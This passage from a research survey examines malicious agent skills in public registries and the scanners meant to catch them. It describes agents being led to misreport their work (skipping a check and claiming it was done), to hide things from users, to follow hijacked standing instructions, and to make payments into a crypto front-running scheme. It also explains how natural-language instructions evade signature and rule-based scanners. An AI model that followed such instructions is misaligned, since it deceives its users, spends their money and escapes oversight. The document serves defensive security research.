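A small share of the malicious skills in these collections target the agent instead of the computer. Liu and colleagues call 16 of their 157 "Agent Hijackers" because these skills try to override the agent's instructions and do not download outside code. One posed as a tool for keeping the AI truthful but contained five separate override instructions. All 16 must also have shown at least one of the four runtime signs, because the researchers reviewed only skills that did.

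Guo and colleagues found a similar group among the 703 skills they collected from public sources for MalSkillBench. Of these, 607 (86.3%) told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. Two accounts published 569 of the 703. Only 12 skills (1.7%) attacked the agent's goals, identity or instructions. The researchers classified five of the 12 as goal hijacking and one as content manipulation, the two categories closest to steering.

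Some of these skills would affect the agent long after the user had finished with them. One, project-init, changed the agent's settings so that every new session began by fetching and running the attacker's code. Two others, moltbookagent and publish-dist, rewrote the agent's standing instructions so that it would serve the publisher's project, collect the instructions of other agents and spread the project to them.

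The 1.7% is a share of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues found, so it does not measure how common such attacks are in a registry. They started from published reports of malicious skills, then looked for others by the same authors or with similar tags and topics. This method was unlikely to find kinds of harm that nobody had reported.

Security companies have reported more attacks on agents. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes skills that quietly change what the agent does in its next session. Zenity (2026) announced in August, while launching its own service for testing skills, that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. Some of them manipulated the agent's configuration.

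### Letssendit and the skills that passed screening

Unit 42 found clearer cases of harm through an agent's ordinary work. In a survey of ClawHub from February to May 2026, it identified five malicious skills that the registry's screening had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and delivered programs that steal data from Macs. A third delivered Atomic Stealer from the same server that ClawHavoc had used months before. The remaining two, money-radar and letssendit, were financial schemes that worked through instructions to the agent.

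Letssendit used many people's agents to launch a cryptocurrency token called SENDIT. According to Unit 42, the scheme had four steps:

1. Each agent followed SKILL.md and, on its own, paid SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, into the operator's wallet.
2. Once enough agents had joined, the operator would buy SENDIT before allocating any to the agents. The price of such a token rises with each purchase, so the operator would pay the least.
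3. The token would go on public sale on pump.fun, a site for launching tokens, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.
4. The operator could sell at the higher price, leaving later buyers with tokens that were losing value, then repeat the scheme with a new wallet.

Unit 42 calls this "agentic front-running". Front-running means buying before other people do, knowing that their purchases are coming. The operator knew because the skill had arranged those purchases.

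The user had given the agent the ability to make payments, so the scheme did not need to steal a password or install a program. Unit 42's list of hostile addresses includes the website behind money-radar but not the one behind letssendit. For letssendit, Unit 42 gives only the skill's name and its file hash, which matches only exact copies.

Letssendit only partly fits the definition of behavioural harm. Users would be worse off than with an honest skill for joint purchases, because the operator bought first at their expense. It is unclear from Unit 42's account whether the publisher disclosed this on the listing page. Some users may also have installed the skill hoping to profit from a coordinated launch, in which case they helped mislead the outside buyers.

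The size of the damage is also unknown, because Unit 42 explains how the scheme worked but does not report how many agents took part or how much money anyone lost. It also does not report how many skills it examined, so its five cases cannot be turned into a rate.

### Why the published rates differ so much

Even for malware, the published rates are far apart. Unit 42 cites an estimate by the security company Bitdefender that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks after release carried malicious payloads. The Hacker News reported Koi's count of 341 malicious skills out of 2,857 on ClawHub. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, including credential theft and backdoors. The larger surveys found much lower rates:

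| Source | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, in The Hacker News | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |

Much of the difference probably comes from timing and place. Koi examined ClawHub while the ClawHavoc campaign was filling it with malicious skills, and 335 of the 341 that Koi found used the campaign's fake prerequisites. Etteib and colleagues examined ClawHub when it had about ten times as many skills, and confirmed that 48 of 30,228 were malicious, or 0.16%. They had also set their detector to raise few false alarms, so it would have missed some attacks.

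A few prolific publishers can also change the rate. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues identified, one publisher made 85, each imitating a different brand. Without that publisher, the share of skills that are malicious falls from 0.16% to 0.07%.

Automated scans cover more skills but provide less information about each one. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75% of them. The researchers inspected the highest-scoring skills and found that most were legitimate security tools, which naturally mention passwords and dangerous commands. They suggest treating 1.75% as a lower bound on risky content, but the share of malicious skills could be lower because so many of the top results were harmless. A skill that quietly wastes tokens could score very low because it need not mention passwords or dangerous commands.

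Combining the existing datasets would not provide a count of behavioural harm. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines many of them, excludes the 67,453 ClawHub skills collected by Koc and colleagues from its core set of malicious examples because only automated scanners had labelled them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that studies of agent skills generally report whether a skill is meant to cause harm. To count behavioural harm, researchers would need to measure how each skill affects the user's results and costs and the advice they receive.

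### What it would take to estimate the frequency

User complaints are a poor guide to how common these skills are, because agents waste tokens and make mistakes even without them, and a user whose bill doubled could reasonably blame the model. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) classified about 18% of agents' output tokens as waste in ordinary runs. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent's wasted output was longer than the entire output of another agent that solved the same task.

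Researchers who run the skills could also mistake an honest skill for a malicious one if they counted every skipped check as an attack. In one of the paired runs by Zhou and colleagues, an honest skill ended with a step for saving and documenting the work. The agent stopped there, although without the skill it had gone on to validate the result. Token use was only 9% higher with the skill, too small an increase to reveal the skipped check.

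A proper estimate would start with a random sample of skills instead of ones that a scanner had flagged. Suppose researchers test 300 random skills from ClawHub with a perfectly reliable method and find no behavioural harm. If 1% of all skills were harmful, the chance of finding none would be about 5% (0.99^300). The researchers could be fairly confident that the true share was below 1%, but a registry of 67,453 skills could still contain more than 600 harmful ones.

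Liu and colleagues found that 0.16% of skills were malicious. To rule out a share of harmful skills that low, a survey would need to test about 1,900 skills. Detecting a ten-point drop in quality would take about 400 runs per skill, or about 750,000 in all. Detecting strong steering towards an unusual product would take only ten runs per skill, or about 19,000 in all.

Without such a survey, publishers' incentives are only a rough guide to which harms are common. Someone whose skill can run commands on a user's computer may earn more by stealing a cryptocurrency wallet than by collecting commissions. A publisher gains nothing from wasting tokens unless they also sell tokens or want to harm a competitor. Steering makes money and is less risky than theft, because it needs no malware and can pass as ordinary advice. Steering is therefore plausibly more common than wasting tokens, and there is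 at least one known example of it, money-radar.

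## Why signature-based scanners miss these instructions

A signature-based scanner looks for the traces that malware leaves in files. An instruction that makes an agent skip part of its work and claim to have done it leaves no such trace, because it is ordinary prose.

### One dishonest skill, check by check

The dishonest minutes skill makes the agent skip the comparison with the attendance list and then report that it has checked the names. Suppose the package also includes a short, harmless script that formats the finished minutes, so the scanner has some code to examine.

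The scanner first looks up each file's hash in a database of known malicious files. It finds no match because nobody has reported this skill. VirusTotal would also pass the files to its antivirus engines (about seventy, according to Koc and colleagues). The engines look for malicious code, and neither file contains any.

Next, the scanner searches the text for patterns, such as phrases that tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, the documentation for one of ClawHub's scanners, lists 64 patterns for text and code. The text patterns cover commands to ignore safety rules, instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters, and instructions to send the conversation elsewhere. The minutes skill contains none of these. The closest pattern is "behavior manipulation", defined as subtle instructions that alter the agent's decisions. That describes the skill's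 effect, but a text pattern has to match particular words, and the publisher can write the instruction in words that many legitimate skills also use.

The scanner parses each script and looks for risky operations, such as starting another program or running text as code. It also applies YARA rules, which describe features that related malware shares, and checks whether the script uses any capability the skill has not declared. The formatting script reads one file and writes another. If the skill had no script, like about nine in ten skills on ClawHub, these checks would have nothing to examine.

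Data-flow analysis, also called taint tracking, follows sensitive data through a program and raises an alarm if it reaches a dangerous destination. It would detect a script that reads a password, stores it in a variable and later sends it over the network. The fault in the minutes skill is that nothing compares the names with the attendance list. Data-flow analysis would not find that comparison in the honest version either, because the language model makes it rather than the script.

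Finally, the scanner extracts any web addresses and checks their reputation. The minutes skill has none.

SkillSpector combines its findings into a score from 0 to 100. It adds 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, and multiplies the result by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. Scores up to 20 count as safe. With no findings, the minutes skill scores 0. NVIDIA rates the behaviour manipulation pattern as medium, so even if it matched, the score would be 13 and the skill would still count as safe.

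A legitimate skill can score far worse than a malicious one. Koc and colleagues describe scald/granola, a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer through their existing login. ClawScan, ClawHub's own LLM-based scanner, rated it clean. NVIDIA's SkillSpector gave it a score of 100, and NVIDIA recommends against installing anything that scores above 50. The score mostly reflects how much a skill can access, and a notes tool that uses the user's login can access a lot.

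SkillSpector also has an optional second stage, in which a language model reviews the skill. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* describes this stage as comparing what a skill is claimed to do with what its code appears to do. The code in the minutes skill does what the publisher claims, so this comparison would find no mismatch. The model might still detect the instruction to skip the check, but that would depend on how it judged the prose.

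### Why more rules would not solve the problem

Malware usually depends on something exact, such as the address of a download. The download fails if one character of the address is wrong, so the publisher has to include the address somewhere, and an analyst who finds it can add it to a list of signatures. An instruction to a language model has no such fixed part, because the model can follow any wording that conveys the meaning. For example, there are many ways to say that a step is unnecessary.

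Scanners can't read everything a model can. NVIDIA says the SkillSpector scanner may miss patterns in languages other than English, can't analyse text in images or compiled and encrypted code, and doesn't run the skill. Offline, it checks packages against only a short built-in list of vulnerable ones.

The images in *MMSkillRisk* show that a scanner's alerts can be misleading in such cases. The paper compared the alerts for each compromised skill with those for the clean original and found them largely the same. Most came from content already in the clean version, so when a scanner flagged a compromised skill, it was usually for something other than the attack.

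Publishers can also rewrite a skill to avoid detection. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that some scanners then miss it, while others catch it only because they flag almost everything.

A broader rule would match more wordings but also more legitimate skills. For example, a skill for rough drafts may tell the agent to skip proofreading because the user will edit the text anyway, and many skills with a checklist tell the agent to report when a check is complete. Koc and colleagues ran a rough keyword search over the skills in their snapshot and found that 79.8% mentioned operations related to sensitive data, 29.9% mentioned persistence or scheduled tasks, and 25.6% mentioned network access or remote control. Both attackers and people who use agents for ordinary work need these capabilities.

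Whether an instruction is honest also depends on what the listing page discloses, and a rule that matches one sentence cannot take that into account. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude from their scanner tests that a skill is usually malicious because of how its parts relate, such as whether the advertised task justifies a command or a change to the agent's role.

The harm also depends on what the agent does. One model might follow the instruction and skip the attendance list, while another might check the names anyway, but the scanner would process the same SKILL.md in both cases. Even a recording of the computer's activity may show little. In Guo and colleagues' sandbox runs, a working attack in code typically left seven matching traces, such as a file it opened or a connection it made, while attacks in text left none that the researchers could rely on.

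Some behavioural harm falls outside what security scanners are meant to find. NVIDIA distinguishes scanning, which checks whether a skill is safe to release, from evaluation, which checks whether it improves an agent's output. A skill that lowers the quality of meeting minutes could pass the scan and fail the evaluation, and a user who sees only the scan result would not know about the failure.

### Detection rates in MalSkillBench

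Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners, in 12 configurations, on the 3,944 malicious skills in MalSkillBench and 4,000 benign ones. A false alarm is a benign skill that a scanner flagged.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 82 |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | Fixed rules | 18.6% | 229 |
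| SkillScan | Fixed rules | 14.5% | 244 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 384 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 548 |
| Skill Security Scan | Fixed rules | 8.7% | 858 |
| SkillScan-Security | Fixed rules | 84.0% | 2,542 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| LLM Guard | Language model | 44.6% | 1,215 |
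| Cisco Skill Scanner, LLM mode | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |

VirusTotal and Snyk Agent Scan raised very few false alarms but missed more than 70% of the malicious skills. SkillScan-Security was the only scanner with fixed rules that found most of them, but it also flagged 64% of the benign skills. Skill Security Scan did worse than guessing, since it flagged 21% of the benign skills and 9% of the malicious ones. Popular benign skills may contain more of the commands that its rules flag.

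Scanners with fixed rules did worst when the attack was in text. Cisco's rules found 46.9% of attacks in code, 72.0% of attacks split between code and instructions, and 18.7% of attacks in text alone. In the skills most like the dishonest minutes skill, one to three sentences carry the attack and the rest is harmless. Sentry's fixed rules found 5.1% of these. Snyk, which makes one of the scanners in the table, warns that natural-language attacks evade code-based detection.

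Guo and colleagues note that VirusTotal and Cisco's fixed rules have little to flag when an attack consists only of instructions. In MalSkillBench, Sentry's full mode found more than 91% of the skills for every behaviour, including goal hijacking and content manipulation, the two closest to steering. The other two leading configurations, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's LLM mode, found only 35.8% and 32.1% of the content manipulation skills. Both had their steepest drop on this behaviour and did better on goal hijacking.

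Scanners may detect behavioural harm even less often than these figures suggest. Guo and colleagues built the attacks that target the agent's reasoning from collections of known prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. These often contain conspicuous demands. A sentence that tells the agent to skip the attendance list would probably be harder to recognise.

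Guo and colleagues also tested 11 older tools that other developers had built for related problems, five to detect malicious code packages and six to detect prompt injection. OSSGadget, a package scanner, found 97.3% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter for language models, flagged only six harmless skills but found just 12.9% of the malicious ones.

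Combining code scanners with text scanners did not help. When a flag from either tool counted, some pairs caught every malicious skill but also flagged nearly all the legitimate ones. When both tools had to flag a skill, the pairs with almost no false alarms caught at most 5% of the malicious ones. Each tool examined only the code or only the text, so neither could check whether the two matched.

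### Why VirusTotal did well on real samples

VirusTotal found 87.9% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources, but 21.6% of those in the full benchmark. Snyk Agent Scan found 77.2% and 28.7%, respectively. Tested only on real samples, VirusTotal would have ranked among the best scanners, although Cisco's LLM mode found more, at 98.2%.

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of attacks. Of the 703 skills, 609 delivered malware, mostly through a fake prerequisite, and VirusTotal found 99.3% of those. It did poorly on everything else:

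| Behaviour | Real samples | Found by VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Malware delivery | 609 | 99.3% |
| Credential theft | 33 | 9.1% |
| Data exfiltration | 18 | 16.7% |
| Privilege escalation | 15 | 6.7% |

These percentages imply that VirusTotal detected about 605 of the malware-delivery skills and only about 13 of the other 94. It detected about 230 (7%) of the 3,241 skills in the benchmark that were not real samples.

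The mix of attacks is only part of the explanation. Across the whole benchmark, VirusTotal detected 73.3% of the skills that delivered malware. Nearly all of those detections were real samples, so it must have detected fewer than one in ten of the other malware-delivery skills, most of which the researchers had generated. Those skills behaved the same way as the real samples, but VirusTotal had not seen them before.

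The researchers found the real samples by starting from published reports of malicious skills, which antivirus companies also read. No engine flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill package when VirusTotal (2026) analysed it in February. By the time of the benchmark, VirusTotal flagged almost every real skill of this type, presumably because antivirus companies had added detections. The 87.9% therefore measures how well VirusTotal recognises previously reported attacks. It would probably have been much lower on the day the publishers uploaded the skills.

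### Three scanners on ClawHub

Koc and colleagues compared scanner results from VirusTotal, ClawHub's own pattern search and SkillSpector for 67,453 ClawHub skills. The table shows how often each scanner flagged skills with each ClawScan verdict.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Pattern search | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
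| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The researchers conclude that VirusTotal specialises in finding malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector specialises in finding skills with too much power or too little disclosure. A suspicious verdict means that the skill needs review before anyone trusts it, though it may be honest. For example, gumadeiras/roku, a genuine remote control for Roku televisions by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was rated suspicious because it could also take commands through channels that its documentation did not properly disclose.

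SkillSpector flagged 6.8% of the 206 malicious skills, but the dataset contains no SkillSpector result for 192 of them. It flagged all 14 of the others, so the 6.8% figure does not show that SkillSpector fails to recognise malicious skills. Fewer than 2% of the clean and suspicious skills lacked a result, so something about the malicious ones kept them out of SkillSpector's results. ClawHub may have blocked them before SkillSpector ran, but Koc and colleagues do not establish the cause.

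VirusTotal's 72.8% is not a detection rate either, because ClawScan's language model was given the results from all three scanners before it issued its verdicts. If the model had labeled exactly the skills that VirusTotal flagged as malicious, VirusTotal would appear to have found 100% of the malicious skills. The model did not simply copy VirusTotal, since it judged only 150 of the 5,225 flagged skills to be malicious. But its verdicts still depend partly on the scanners' results, so they cannot serve as ground truth for testing the scanners. Koc and colleagues therefore call the verdicts "silver" labels and propose having people review the disputed cases.

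The dataset is better suited to measuring how often the scanners agree. All three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69% of the total, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills but the pattern search flagged only 6.6%, so all three could have flagged the same skill in at most 6.6% of cases. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the pattern search flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged, which is only modest agreement given that it flagged nearly half of all skills.

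The dishonest minutes skill would most likely be among the 31,853 skills that no scanner flagged. ClawScan rated 5,333 of these suspicious and 50 malicious, so it can act on evidence that the scanners miss. Koc and colleagues say the evidence against the malicious skills came from their origin, their metadata and ClawHub's moderation records. One of these skills openly promoted ways to get past websites' bot checks, which does not necessarily harm the person who installs the skill.

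### Where signature-based scanners remain useful

A low false-alarm rate matters a lot in a registry where nearly all skills are harmless. In a registry of 100,000 skills, again with 200 of them malicious, VirusTotal would find 43 of the malicious skills and raise about 100 false alarms at the rates reported in MalSkillBench. Sentry's full mode would find 197 but raise more than 23,000 false alarms. A small team could review all of VirusTotal's alerts but not all of Sentry's.

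VirusTotal's real false-alarm rate is probably higher than the benchmark suggests. Guo and colleagues took their honest skills from the most downloaded ones on ClawHub. All of these had passed ClawHub's screening, which included VirusTotal, so ClawHub may have already removed some of the honest skills that VirusTotal would have flagged. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 4.4% of the skills that ClawScan rated clean. If all of those were false alarms, the same rate would produce about 4,400 false alarms in the registry of 100,000 skills, still far fewer than Sentry's.

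Signature matching also takes little compute. A hash lookup uses no tokens, which helps make daily rescans of a whole catalogue practical. Fixed rules always give the same result for the same file, whereas a language model may not.

These scanners work very well against known malware, detecting 99.3% of real malware-delivery skills. They can also help with behavioural harm once someone has identified a harmful skill, because a registry can record the skill's hash and block exact copies, even if the skill contains no malware. But someone still has to discover the first copy by other means, and the publisher can get around the block by changing a word and uploading the skill again.

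## What a scanner would have to detect instead

To find a harmful skill that nobody has reported yet, a scanner needs evidence of the harm itself. That evidence differs for each kind of harm, and most of it means little until a tester compares it with something else:

| Harm | Observable sign | What to compare it with | Is reading the skill enough? | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
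| Quality loss | More errors or omissions in the results | Results with the honest version on the same tasks | No, the agent must do the tasks | Incompetent skills and chance variation |
| Steering | One product or supplier comes up unusually often | Recommendations with the honest version, and the listing page | Sometimes, if SKILL.md names the product | Honest skills with a sensible default |
| Cost inflation | More tokens and steps for the same result | Token use with the honest version on the same tasks | No, reading cannot show the size of the increase | Thorough skills and chance variation |
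| Misreporting | A claim that the log contradicts | The log of the same run, then runs with the honest version | No, the agent must make the claim | Agents that make false claims without any skill |
| Concealment instruction | An instruction to keep something from the user | The listing page and the user's interests | Usually | Instructions about style, confidentiality or unattended work |
| Behaviour outside the declared purpose | An action that the description gives no reason to expect | The name, description and listing page | Often, unless the skill fetches content later | Poor documentation |

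A careful reader can often find concealment instructions and undeclared behaviour by comparing SKILL.md with the listing page. A reader can only suspect problems with quality and cost. An instruction to check everything twice may look wasteful, but a tester has to run the agent to learn whether it follows the instruction and how many tokens that takes. Reading SKILL.md can reveal some steering but not all of it. Anyone who read money-radar's SKILL.md could see that the agent had to use the publisher's links, but the products were on a website and could change at any time.

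A single log can prove some misreporting, but a language model can do some checks without leaving an entry in the log. If the agent writing the minutes says it checked the names against the attendance list, a log showing that it never opened the list proves the claim false. But if the agent did open the list, the log doesn't show whether it compared the names. The tester could put a misspelt name in the transcript and see whether the agent corrects it.

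### Comparing declared and actual behaviour

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes an automated way to look for undeclared behaviour. Wu and colleagues developed the method, which uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading project files or sending data over the network. It has three steps:

1. Parsers and a language model read the skill's metadata and list the capabilities that the publisher declares. Call this set D.
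2. Code analysis tools read any scripts, and a language model reads the instructions, to list the capabilities that the skill actually uses. Call this set A. The model has to quote a passage from the skill for each capability it reports.
3. A program compares the two sets. Capabilities in A but not in D are undisclosed, and those in D but not in A are unused.

If a skill for writing meeting minutes declares that it reads and writes files, but its instructions also have the agent send the transcript to a server, network access is an undisclosed capability.

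At least one mismatch appeared in 80.0% of skills, counting only mismatches that an automated grouping step could assign to a category. Counting every skill and every mismatch raises the share to 91.0%, so a mismatch alone is very weak evidence of malice. Documentation errors caused 38.2% of the mismatches that Wu and colleagues classified, more than any other cause, and some publishers had copied a list of permissions from a template.

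Wu and colleagues used 15 fixed rules and a language model to separate hostile mismatches from careless ones, and still classified 4,397 skills (8.8%) as malicious. That rate is about 55 times the 0.16% that human reviewers confirmed in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. The studies covered different registries and used different definitions. Wu and colleagues also describe their flagged skills as candidates for review rather than confirmed attacks.

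Unit 42 reports that 96% of undeclared "instruction manipulation", a category that includes concealment, was adversarial, and concludes that almost every such instruction is suspect. But the first of the 15 rules labels any capability in this category as hijacking of the agent. The rule therefore probably produced much of the 96%, and the figure can't show how often honest publishers ask an agent to conceal something.

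The method would miss most behavioural harm. Its list has entries for concealment and silent execution, but none for poor work, biased advice or wasted tokens. The dishonest minutes skill reads a transcript and writes a file, as declared, so D and A match and the skill passes. It would fail only if it also contained an instruction to hide something.

The language model that classified the mismatches occasionally used categories it had not been given. It labelled three mismatches as undisclosed affiliate or referral income, 19 as undisclosed third-party billing and five as deceptive promotion. Nobody confirmed these 27 labels, and they are weak evidence of how common such schemes are, because the earlier steps searched only for the 29 capabilities. They suggest, however, that a model can recognise commercial steering in a skill's text without being asked to look for it.

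Comparing D and A also improved detection of conventional attacks. Wu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 44 real malicious skills, and it identified 14 without the comparison. With the comparison and an automatic override for high-risk evidence, the system identified 28. On the full test set of 906 skills, where most attacks were synthetic, the system found 92.8% of the malicious skills and flagged 2.2% of the benign ones.

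### Adding evidence from a sandbox

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, combined reading with a trial run. Their system works in three stages:

1. A static scan searches the skill's files with 58,674 rules. A match counts only as a lead for later stages.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, using harmless dummy inputs. It has instructions to skip dangerous steps and record what it skipped and why.
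3. A group of language models weighs the evidence against the skill's stated purpose and gives a verdict, citing the files or logs it relied on.

The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

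The full system flagged 68 of 80 malicious skills and 5 of 60 benign ones. Of the 73 skills it flagged, 68 were malicious, so its precision was 0.93. Its recall was 68 out of 80, or 0.85. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and recall are high, was 0.89.

The table shows how the result depended on the evidence. It also gives results for two configurations of Cisco Skill Scanner, an open-source tool, on the same skills.

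| System | Malicious skills found (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill content only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Content and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Content and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Content, static findings and sandbox evidence | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |

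Sandbox evidence made the largest difference, but running the skill may not explain all of it. The sandbox agent, Opus 4.8, also read the skill and recorded which steps it refused, so the system gained a second and probably stronger reader along with the logs. A fairer test would give Opus 4.8 the skill to read without running it.

The comparison with Cisco also depends on the settings. Truong-Le and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner with a small 8-billion-parameter model, while their own system used a 122-billion-parameter model for its main decisions. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the same scanner with a 35-billion-parameter model on other skills. It found 95.1% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the benign ones, compared with the 67% that Truong-Le and colleagues measured. For Cisco's default configuration, Truong-Le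 and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if it triggered any alert, regardless of severity, which helps explain the configuration's 33 false alarms.

False alarms from the researchers' system show how hard it is to judge ordinary setup steps. One benign skill, research-lookup, contained a software vendor's standard installation command and sent an access key to the service the key was for. The sandbox evidence scored 27.5, below the threshold of 35 for a malicious result, and the system labeled the command harmless in one finding. Its final verdict was still malicious, with a score of 92 out of 100.

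An F1 of 0.89 is a poor guide to how well the system would detect behavioural harm. The sandbox records commands, processes, file changes, network traffic and the agent's output. For the dishonest minutes skill, the logs would show the agent reading a transcript and writing a file, but not that the minutes left out two decisions, because the dummy inputs have no correct answers and there is no run of an honest version to compare against. The patterns that raise the sandbox score cover attacks such as bypassing permissions, downloading and running programs, and uploading files.

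Truong-Le and colleagues separate the sandbox agent's statements from its logged actions, so a statement about sending a password does not count as evidence that the agent sent one. A tester could use the same separation to detect misreporting, by looking for checks that the agent reported but that don't appear in the logs.

Sandbox results also depend on the tasks the agent is given. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a system that identifies the risky parts of each skill and generates tasks to exercise them. In one example, a file organiser gets a folder containing a credentials file, to test what the agent does with the credentials. Detecting quality loss would instead require tasks that are typical of the skill's normal use and have answers a tester can grade.

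### Finding suspicious passages by attention

Another approach uses less computation by selecting only a few passages for a capable model to read. As a language model processes text, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that affects how much that token contributes to the next step. Etteib and colleagues reasoned that a malicious instruction has to attract attention for an agent to follow it. They used a small model to score each passage, averaging the attention each token received across the model's last four layers and then adding up the averages. A larger model judged only the five highest-scoring passages.

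In the laboratory test, the malicious passage ranked among the top five in 86% of the malicious skills and among the top ten in 95%. Most of the missed skills were missed at the next stage, where the larger model often failed to recognise the malicious passage. Judging the selected passages of 134,934 skills cost an estimated $34, compared with $76 for having the same model read every skill in full.

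The method might not work as well for behavioural harm. "Skip the attendance list" is a plain instruction that may attract no more attention than the instructions around it, yet the agent can still follow it. Etteib and colleagues did not test instructions of this kind. Even if the method selected the passage, the larger model would have to recognise an instruction to do less work as harmful.

### Harm that scanners notice and dismiss

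Some LLM-based scanners already detect behavioural harm but let it through. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, then read the reports and logs to find out why scanners missed malicious ones. In 64.3% to 90.4% of the LLM-based scanners' misses, depending on the scanner, the scanner had identified the harmful content but then rated the problem as minor or dismissed it.

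Two of these cases involved steering. One skill contained instructions to favour a particular vendor when evaluating language models. The scanner skill-vetter detected them but treated them as dishonest output rather than an attack on the system. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard found instructions in a financial analysis skill to bias company valuations, and dismissed them as a compliance issue. Both scanners identified the bias but did not count biased advice as a security threat.

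Changing a scanner's instructions may therefore help it catch some of the skills it missed. Yang and colleagues revised skill-vetter's prompt to address the errors they had found, then tested the revised prompt on new skills. Average F1 rose in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The largest improvement on the main datasets was with GPT-5.4, where false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 among 150 benign skills, and misses fell from about 11 to 6 among 150 malicious ones. The researchers did not report results for steering separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to it.

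A scanner with a broader definition of harm could also raise more false alarms. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that had contributed to false alarms, and 345 concerned a mismatch between a skill's declared and actual behaviour. In 43% of these, the mismatch was real but not malicious. In 18%, the publisher had merely not listed the skill's permissions, and in 39% the scanner was wrong or had too little evidence. Instructions that sounded suspicious caused another 284 findings. In one case, a scanner flagged a skill for telling the agent to continue to the next phase of a task without asking permission, although the workflow was meant to run that way.

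Verdicts can also change even if the skill hasn't. Yang and colleagues ran the LLM-based scanners three times on 129 of the 157 skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts on 64.3% of them, SkillSpector on 57.4% and Cisco's scanner on 16.3%. Average F1 stayed fairly stable for most scanners because the changes partly cancelled out, but a publisher's skill could still pass one scan and fail the next.

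### How many flagged skills would be malicious

Suppose the full system from *The Devil Wears Markdown* scanned the 98,380 skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, of which 157 were confirmed as malicious:

- malicious skills flagged: 157 × 68/80 ≈ 133
- benign skills flagged: 98,223 × 5/60 ≈ 8,185
- malicious share of all flagged skills: 133 ÷ (133 + 8,185) ≈ 1.6%

A reviewer would therefore find about one malicious skill in every 62 flagged. At ten minutes per skill, reviewing all 8,318 would take one person about 35 working weeks, and the scanner would still have missed 24 malicious skills.

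F1 doesn't reveal this problem because it depends on the share of malicious skills in the test. More than half of the 140 test skills were malicious, compared with one in 627 in this registry. At the registry's share, the same error rates would lower F1 from 0.89 to about 0.03.

The calculation assumes that the registry contains 157 malicious skills. When Yang and colleagues relabelled those skills by a stricter standard that required clear evidence of intent, they confirmed only 95, which would lower the malicious share of flagged skills to about 1.0%. The true number could also be much higher. If it were near the 4,000 estimated earlier from the unconfirmed candidates, the share would be about 30%.

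The calculation also assumes that the error rates in the test apply to the registry. The test produced five false alarms among 60 skills, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be from 3.6% to 18%. That range gives a malicious share of 0.7% to 3.6%. The calculation excludes skills with behavioural harm.

Other published scanners have the same problem. The next table applies their error rates to the same 98,380 skills. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different test sets.

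| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Benign skills flagged | Malicious share of flagged skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, default (Truong-Le and colleagues) | 91% | 55% | 0.3% |
| Full system (Truong-Le and colleagues) | 85% | 8.3% | 1.6% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 (Yang and colleagues) | 93% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Declared against actual behaviour (Wu and colleagues) | 93% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

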